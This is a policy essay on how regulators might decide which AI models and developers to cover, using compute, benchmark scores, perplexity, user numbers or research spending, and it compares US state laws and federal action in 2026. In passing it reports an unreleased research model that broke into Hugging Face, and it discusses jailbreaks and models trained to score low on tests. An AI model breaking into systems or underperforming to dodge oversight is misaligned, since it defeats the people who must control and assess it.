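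Training compute is still useful for giving regulators advance notice of models that may be very capable. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations is spending a great deal of money in the hope of producing such a model, so a regulator can reasonably require it to give notice and prepare its security before training starts. Regulators have much less reason to treat a smaller run as evidence that the model will be safe. Once a model exists, they can test it whatever its compute, and strong performance on a dangerous task should count for more than the number of operations used to train the model.

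## Measuring capability by tests and by number of users

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that nobody had yet found a feature of models that worked better than training compute as a trigger for regulation. That October, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, by three outside experts (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). They suggest giving each model a set of existing tests and combining the results into one score. A model that scores at least as well as a chosen reference model would count as having the high-impact capabilities that put it in the AI Act's higher tier.

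### One score from four tests

The proposed basket contains six benchmarks, but the worked example uses only four:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, hard science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a collection of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

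The other two test whether a model can work through longer jobs with software tools, such as repairing faults in real programs.

Hobbhahn and colleagues collected results on the four tests for 33 models. They then had to decide how much each test should count, and used a statistical method called principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first step puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by how widely its scores vary. The method then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that separates the models most, while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. Because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this sum works as a rough measure of general ability. It accounts for 69% of the variation in the table. The resulting formula is:

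Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The formula takes test results as fractions, so 70% becomes 0.70. The constant at the end gives the average model in the table a score of zero, and a model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90.

GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' results on it were closer together, so a gain of one percentage point means more. On the common scale, each test contributes about a quarter of the total. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore expect a plain average to give much the same result, and recommend such a simplified version if the regulator wants something easy to explain. That seems the better choice for a law, since a developer could see at once why its model was covered.

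### Drawing the line

The formula doesn't determine how high a score is high enough. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues took OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which puts the threshold at 0.99. Here is how the formula would treat two invented models:

| | Model A's result | Points | Model B's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.72 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
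| MATH-level-5 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | 1.37 | | 0.67 |

Model A is above the line and Model B below it.

Under the proposal, developers run the tests in tiers to save money. A model that gets less than 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing, and the regulator assumes it lacks high-impact capabilities. The next tier requires 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both tiers take the remaining tests and get a score. Model B passes both, so its developer would have to run the whole basket of tests to learn that the model isn't covered.

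All nine models in the table that scored at least as high as GPT-4o would have passed these tiers, so the shortcut would not have missed any of them. It could still miss a small model with strong reasoning and patchy general knowledge. For example, a model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 70% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval would score 2.65, far above the line, but its testing would end after MMLU-Pro.

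The method corrects some of the errors of a compute threshold. It covers DeepSeek-V3, which scores 1.83, and leaves out Llama 3.1 405B, which scores only 0.52 despite having used more training compute. The small reasoning model o1-mini ranks third of the 33 models.

The choice of reference model matters more than the weights. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview instead of GPT-4o, only o1-preview and o3-mini would have qualified. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. They leave the decision to the regulator because it depends on law and policy as well as measurement.

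Models close to the threshold will be contentious wherever it is set. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o, a gap equivalent to about three of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond.

### Errors in the table

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking depends on the choice of tests. When they left out one of the four tests at a time, only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. The ranking also changed little when they left out some of the models.

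A stable ranking can still contain bad measurements. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored −2.66, well below Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, because it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. The table also lists Llama 2 7B at 73% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, which is hardly credible. That figure may be one of the few missing results that were filled in with estimates.

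Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures, and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous. They want the regulator to specify exactly how to run each test, and perhaps to supply the software. Such detail matters because a regulator that trusted the DeepSeek-R1 result would have exempted one of the most capable open-weight models of the time.

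### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right and it no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval was saturated. In their table, o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5.

Its overall score was 3.11, so no later model could beat it by more than 1.79 points, less than the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o. Frontier models have kept improving. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks and has no fixed maximum, OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 159 in March 2026. On the original four tests, the best models of 2026 would probably all score near the top. The formula could still distinguish them from GPT-4o, but it would be of little use for deciding which of them are the most advanced,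 as the AI Act's definition requires.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore have the regulator update the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months, with help from an expert group. But their rule for retiring a test is rather lax. A test counts as saturated only when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. If the best three models scored 97%, 96% and 95%, the test would stay, even if most of the remaining errors came from faulty questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues would, however, let the regulator lower the maximum to allow for such questions.

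Updating every six months is also very fast for a public authority. The example reflects the models of February 2025, but the Joint Research Centre published it in October, when it was already due for an update under the paper's own schedule. Frequent updates also make the law harder to plan for. A developer starting a long training run could calculate how much compute it would use, but could not know which tests and reference model would apply when the run finished.

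### Developers who want a low score

If a high score brings extra duties, a developer may want a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to get it. The developer can train the model to do worse, either generally or on one test, or leave the model unchanged and run the test badly, for instance by giving the model poor tools.

The main reassurance is that a low score would hurt a company's marketing, since companies use the same benchmarks to impress customers. The proposal would also forbid developers to train on the test questions in order to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. Detailed instructions would leave less room for running a test badly. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count. The regulator could also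 keep some questions secret.

These measures should work fairly well for models on sale, but less well for those a developer keeps to itself. The tiers also make cheating easier. If the developer of Model A lowered its MMLU-Pro result from 70% to 64%, the full formula would still give the model a score of 1.21, above the threshold, but nobody would calculate that score.

### General skill and specific danger

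Even a score that nobody has manipulated measures general ability, and the principal component leaves out almost a third of the variation in the results. A model could be unremarkable at science questions overall and still know a great deal about one class of pathogens. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion report for the Joint Research Centre, argues that general scores can miss such dangers in models behind the frontier.

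Vanschoren therefore proposes two triggers, one for general capability and one for harmful tendencies that show up in safety benchmarks. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests of general ability, manipulation and loss of control. Models that did well on general ability or raised concerns on the other tests would then take more expensive tests for particular dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Models meant for high-risk fields like medical diagnosis would also take these tests, whatever their general ability, so the trigger would still depend partly on use.

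Safety tests are less mature than the general ones. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly well developed but says those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to send it money, which may reveal little about how well it would persuade a person. Fixed tests can also miss dangers nobody thought to include, so Vanschoren wants human experts to attack the models as well.

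Ball and Ramakrishnan have a more basic objection to using dangerous properties as a trigger. If finding such a property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one or disclose any it finds. This would be especially harmful because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which ones should cause concern.

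The objection that developers will avoid testing is convincing where they decide what to test. It applies much less to general benchmarks, which developers run anyway for research and marketing. Legislators can also avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and using something else to decide which models the law covers, such as compute or a general score. The AI Act's higher tier mostly works this way. Under such a rule, a developer can't escape the law by not testing, but it might still test carelessly, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the tests.

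### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that needs no exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text after pre-training. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token:

loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

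perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the correct next token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another. Its loss would be about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, and lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2.8 means the model did as well as if it had been choosing at random among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits of this kind a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI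 can get* that they want safeguards in place before each step up.

This is a proposal to restrain development rather than a legal trigger, but a legislator could use the same number to decide which models to regulate. The loss has some advantages over both compute and benchmarks. Better algorithms lower it even if compute stays the same, so it would reflect progress that a compute threshold misses. A developer can also measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before teaching the model to answer questions.

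Its main weakness is that it ignores everything after pre-training. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, set OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but is much less capable than o3, so a trigger based on perplexity alone would have covered GPT-4.5 before o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three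 years apart.

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing one. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. It also isn't always clear what counts as cheating, because a company may have good reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

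Developers' figures can't currently be compared, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. That seems right, but the test set would have to stay secret from the developers, and Pachocki's post doesn't say who should run such a scheme.

Kaplan's third objection is that if developers agreed to a limit and stopped improving pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A threshold that only triggered duties would create a weaker version of the same incentive. Larsen and colleagues worry that developers would also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump as soon as somebody broke or relaxed the limit. They still support the proposal, preferably alongside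 restrictions on that research, because a temporary delay would leave more time to prepare.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is persuasive, even though Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, and Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training. Perplexity would work best as an early-warning trigger for models whose developers have spent little on compute but found better methods.

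### Number of users

The AI Act also lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and the final text kept the 2023 draft's threshold of 10,000 registered business users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, explains how regulators could measure reach more generally. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model.

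The risks that Röttger and colleagues have in mind come mainly from bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question may barely influence any one person, but the effect could matter if millions of people use it, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that the milder harms are almost certainly happening already.

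Röttger and colleagues propose that companies serving many users report how many people send a model more than a set number of requests each month. The company that gives people access to the model would report, whether it is the developer or another company hosting the model. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. They reject public data such as download counts because these measure popularity rather than use, and surveys because few people know which version of a model they are talking to.

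Counting users is harder when companies build products on an API. One API customer may run an app with a million users, but the model's developer sees only the customer. Röttger and colleagues propose that the company running the app also report how many users it has. This would count some people twice, but they consider the double counting negligible.

A trigger based on reach can cover a popular old model that any test of frontier capability would leave out. But regulators can measure reach only after release, too late to require checks beforehand. Some duties may also be a poor fit for models covered because of their reach. Röttger and colleagues found that most of the duties in a draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice could also address bias, but that some, such as protecting the weights, mainly suit very capable models. A company with a popular but mediocre chatbot would gain little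 from protecting its weights against foreign spies.

The number of users is also only a rough measure of how much people depend on a model. A million people who use a chatbot for recipes could easily switch to another. The bank with the loan assistant might have only 200 loan officers using the model, yet be unable to process applications without it. The applicants wouldn't count as users, because Röttger and colleagues exclude people who are only affected by a model's output. They also leave aside the use of models in critical settings, such as financial systems. If many banks relied on the same model, a failure could have very large consequences even if the model had few users. To identify this risk, a regulator would have to ask what the banks use the model for and how quickly they could replace it.

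## Regulating the developer instead of the model

A regulator that relies on compute, test scores or user numbers has to assess each new model separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on compute or combine a spending threshold with a threshold for models.

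Research counts if its "express or foreseeable aim" is to produce a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. The trigger therefore still depends on capability, but on the capability a company is trying to achieve. A court might struggle to define typical human reasoning, but a company that spends a billion dollars a year on general-purpose models would find it hard to deny that it was aiming for such a model.

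### Banks and drug makers

American law regulates medicines product by product. Drugs take years to develop, and nothing a company does after a batch leaves the factory will normally make that batch more dangerous. The law regulates banks largely as companies, with stricter rules for bigger ones. Financial services change quickly, and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky.

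Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer can alter a model at any time, and attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks, ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. The model's safety next month depends partly on how well the company watches for new jailbreaks.

The comparison is convincing for a model that customers reach through an API. It works less well for published weights, which resemble the batch that has left the factory. Bank supervision also depends on trained examiners with access to the bank's records, which a spending threshold doesn't provide. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle what duties covered companies would have. These could range from only disclosing their riskiest activities to permanent inspection, like that of nuclear power plants. Between these, a law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors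 for especially risky decisions.

### What a rule about models can miss

Suppose a company discovers a way to train very capable models cheaply, and a foreign government steals the method. That government can build its own model without copying any weights, so a duty to guard the weights would not have helped. Legislators could list the secrets that need protection, but spies might use the list to learn what to look for.

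Ball and Ramakrishnan give other examples that concern the company more than any model. A developer might hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. It might use a model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends on its trading strategies and staff as well as the model.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A developer may divide a task among hundreds of small models, each trained with too little compute to cross a threshold. Or it may own a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it.

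Most of these examples support broader duties rather than a different trigger. A law with a compute trigger, like SB 53, could also require the company to protect its methods and vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The hundreds of small models are the exception, because a company that trained only small models would never come under the hybrid law.

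Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. If developers must disclose risks whenever they release a new model, the law has to specify whether that includes a fine-tuned version or an old model with new software around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on everything they are training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between. Such a report would have included the unreleased research model that broke into Hugging Face, though OpenAI did not yet understand what its agents were doing.

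### Which companies a spending threshold catches

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing SB 1047. Their report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sorts thresholds into four types and gives a parallel from other law for each:

| Type of threshold | Possible version for AI | Parallel in other law |
|---|---|---|
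| Developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees are exempt from some records of workplace injuries |
| Cost | Training compute | US plants need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter rules |

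Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the type that fits the purpose of the rule. They would also ask how early anyone can know the figure, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it doesn't, which Bommasani and colleagues say happened with an earlier AI law in New York.

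They advise against thresholds based on a developer's overall size. These could miss important developers, because DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly small by headcount. Such thresholds could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

A threshold based on AI research spending avoids the second problem better than the first. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a small recipe chatbot would be far below the threshold. A carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software probably wouldn't be covered either, because that software isn't meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

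The law would cover a phone maker that spent $1.5 billion a year on general-purpose models, even if they were all small, harmless ones for summarising messages and editing photos. Covering it would be a mistake, but would do little harm if the company had to report twice a year on any dangerous capabilities it had found, because its reports would be short. Permanent inspection would be expensive for the company and would take up inspectors whom the government needs elsewhere. Few companies spend a billion dollars on this kind of research, so there can't be many such mistakes.

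Suppose a start-up with 30 employees spends $20 million on a general-purpose model that turns out to be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. That is one-fiftieth of the spending threshold, so the rule would not apply. The model would almost certainly fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations as well. Only a trigger based on what the model can do would cover it, and only if somebody had run the right test.

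Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. If only a few firms behind the frontier made such models, the law could regulate those firms separately. If many did, governments might consider restricting who may possess the models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather see heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. That is a reasonable response to cyberattacks, but protecting infrastructure such as the power grid would not protect people from a biological virus.

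Companies might also try to evade the threshold by spreading their research spending over several subsidiaries. This worries Ball and Ramakrishnan less, since banking and labour law already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. A sudden reorganisation would also be easy to notice, because so few companies are near the frontier.

### Four state measures

American states have combined triggers based on the model with triggers based on the company. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, had two conditions, both about the model: training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the compute had to cost more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost condition because compute would get cheaper, and a threshold on operations alone would eventually have covered ordinary models.

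The laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois keep the compute threshold but use the developer's revenue to decide who has extra duties:

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
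| Annual revenue threshold for extra duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plan, reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, transparency reports | Safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection, yearly audit from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | – | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
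| Sanction | Damages for harm caused by a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

New York adopted this approach late. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 had a compute threshold, but according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, it defined a large developer as a company that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law uses California's revenue threshold instead. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been: a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

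The old test was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, and in one respect better than a revenue test. A start-up can raise $2 billion from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Under the final law, that start-up must publish basic facts about the model on release and report critical safety incidents. But it doesn't need a safety framework or have to send the state regular assessments of the risks from internal use, which are the duties that matter most when a company hasn't yet released its best model.

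Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

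These audits check whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak framework. But an outsider would still examine the company's internal controls, which a test of one model can't assess.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers in Illinois must let employees report concerns anonymously and update them monthly on what has happened. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. This omission matters because an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a company has dropped one of its own safeguards.

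The fines are small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum under the EU AI Act would be at least €15 million. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under any of the three laws, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In California, employees can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

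### A rich developer below the compute threshold

The New York, Illinois and California laws do not cover a developer whose models all stay under 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that figure. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue test therefore applies only to companies that already meet the compute test. Illinois and California use the same structure. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, much of New York's final text came from California's law.

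Verb tense might affect whether a company is still covered after it stops training large models. New York's definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model, so having trained one in the past may be enough to keep a company under the law. The Illinois bill covers a person who "trains" one, so a company that had gone back to smaller models could argue that it no longer qualifies.

Even for a covered company, most duties apply only to its models above the threshold. New York requires a safety framework for the developer's "frontier models", a transparency report for each new one and reports of incidents involving them. Illinois encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with smaller models. Anthropic would not need a transparency report for most of its 2026 Claude models, because they fall below the threshold.

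An earlier version of New York's law would have closed part of this gap by also covering smaller models that a developer had trained on the output of a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The final text leaves out this provision.

The laws therefore deal with only some of the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. New York requires a company's safety framework to explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, including by its own staff, and how it ensures that employees follow the framework. If the company changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to abolish a safeguard quietly. But the law doesn't specifically require the framework to cover secret training methods, and a system of many small models could remain outside the law.

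A legislature could fix most of these problems by covering any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations or spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Replacing "and" with "or" between the compute and revenue tests in the present laws would not work, because it would cover every company with $500 million in revenue, including supermarket chains. The duties would also have to extend to the company's smaller models that are dangerous.

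New York has at least given itself a way to adapt. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the new office that runs the law can make rules. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will have colleagues used to examining companies as well as products.

### The executive order of June 2026

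The federal government has instead acted on individual models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

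This trigger measures one dangerous capability directly, which the state laws don't do. A small model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws could qualify, whatever it cost and whoever made it. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train for a particular result, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

The order made participation voluntary. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would help choose these partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined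 to take part.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days later the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a version of its model Mythos with safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models for everyone.

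The two sides disagree about the reason, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor software flaws. It said that the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

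The legal basis was also uncertain. Export-control law covers technology as well as goods, and the department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it has done for chips. But nobody had used it to control access to an AI model before. Weights are the most obvious thing to control, but a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives them. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't reach that far. The law is also a poor fit according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

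Ordinary customers, including any bank that had built a product on Fable, lost the model within hours of the ban. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also excluded people defending computer systems in allied countries. The government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Both models were available again on 1 July.

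### Does this amount to licensing?

On 26 June, OpenAI offered its next release, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was doing so at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed the next day.

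In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and had already made the case at greater length in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That article argues that the steps together created a licence requirement, though no single one did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. People on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as "involuntary" preapproval in practice, and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* refers to an "ad hoc licensing regime".

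This isn't legally a licensing system, because no statute forbids a company to release a model without permission and the order disclaims any such requirement. But OpenAI acted like a licence applicant when it asked the government, waited, and released its model once the government agreed. The arrangement lacks the protections that a licensing system gives applicants. A bank applying for a licence can read the conditions beforehand and can usually challenge a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in October Conner still listed the question of which models it covers as open.

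### Speed without published criteria

The Commerce Department's letter worked faster than anything in the state laws. New York gives a developer 72 hours just to report an incident. The letter also addressed a jailbreak discovered after release, which a compute threshold would not have caught. If Sacks's account is right and the model could serve as a cyberweapon, waiting several weeks for a hearing would have been irresponsible.

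If Anthropic's account is right, the government removed one company's model for abilities that competitors' models also had. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the ban. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but without published criteria or evidence, outsiders can't tell a justified emergency measure from a punishment. A spending threshold of $1 billion may be crude, but it is the same for every company, whether or not the government likes it.

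The lack of criteria also makes the policy less effective. A developer that doesn't know what result would get its model banned can't design safeguards to meet the standard, and may become reluctant to tell the government about a weakness.

The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which abilities it measures, who decides and how a company can appeal. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's benchmark could become the basis of a workable mandatory system. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress could give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

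A temporary power of this kind would let officials act almost as quickly. They could still have stopped Fable on the evening of 12 June, but they would soon have had to explain to a judge why they had stopped it and not GPT-5.5.

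## How bank supervisors regulate AI through the bank and its uses

A bank supervisor licenses banks, inspects them and can order them to change how they work. It usually lacks these powers over the companies that sell banks software. Supervisors therefore hold a bank responsible for the software it uses, whoever built it. If the loan assistant refuses sound applicants because the developer's model misreads payslips, the supervisor will raise the problem with the bank.

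Holding the bank responsible would make sense even if supervisors had broader powers. The bank chose the model, decided what it would do and is the only party that sees the results. If it could pass the blame to a supplier, it would have little reason to ask difficult questions before buying. But being responsible for a model doesn't help a bank understand it. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and cannot see into.

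Supervisors apply the principle mainly through model risk management and supplier oversight. In model risk management, a bank checks that its models work and that its staff use them properly. Supplier oversight, which American agencies call third-party risk management, covers how a bank chooses, contracts with and monitors outside companies.

### Model risk management

In banking, a "model" is usually a formula that turns data into an estimate, such as the share of borrowers who will default. American agencies issued guidance on such models in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other agencies. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks and published the guidance as Bulletin 2026-13.

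Under the guidance, a model's risk depends partly on its complexity, assumptions and data, and partly on its "materiality", meaning how much the bank's decisions rely on the output and what the output is for. A formula used to pick customers for a marketing letter needs less checking than the same formula used to decide who gets a mortgage. The agencies add that even a sound, accurate model can be risky if a bank misapplies it.

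Suppose the bank scores loan applicants with a regression formula. It would normally validate the formula before first using it, starting with whether the design makes sense and the data suit the purpose. It would then compare predictions with results. If the formula predicted that 2% of approved borrowers would default within a year and 5% did, the bank would look for the cause and perhaps rebuild the formula. It would also keep monitoring the formula, because it can stop working when the economy or the customers change. The people who check the formula need enough expertise and independence to challenge those who built it, and enough standing to get it changed.

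The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, although a supplier may withhold the code, data or methodology. The bank should still learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and either validate the model or have an outsider do so.

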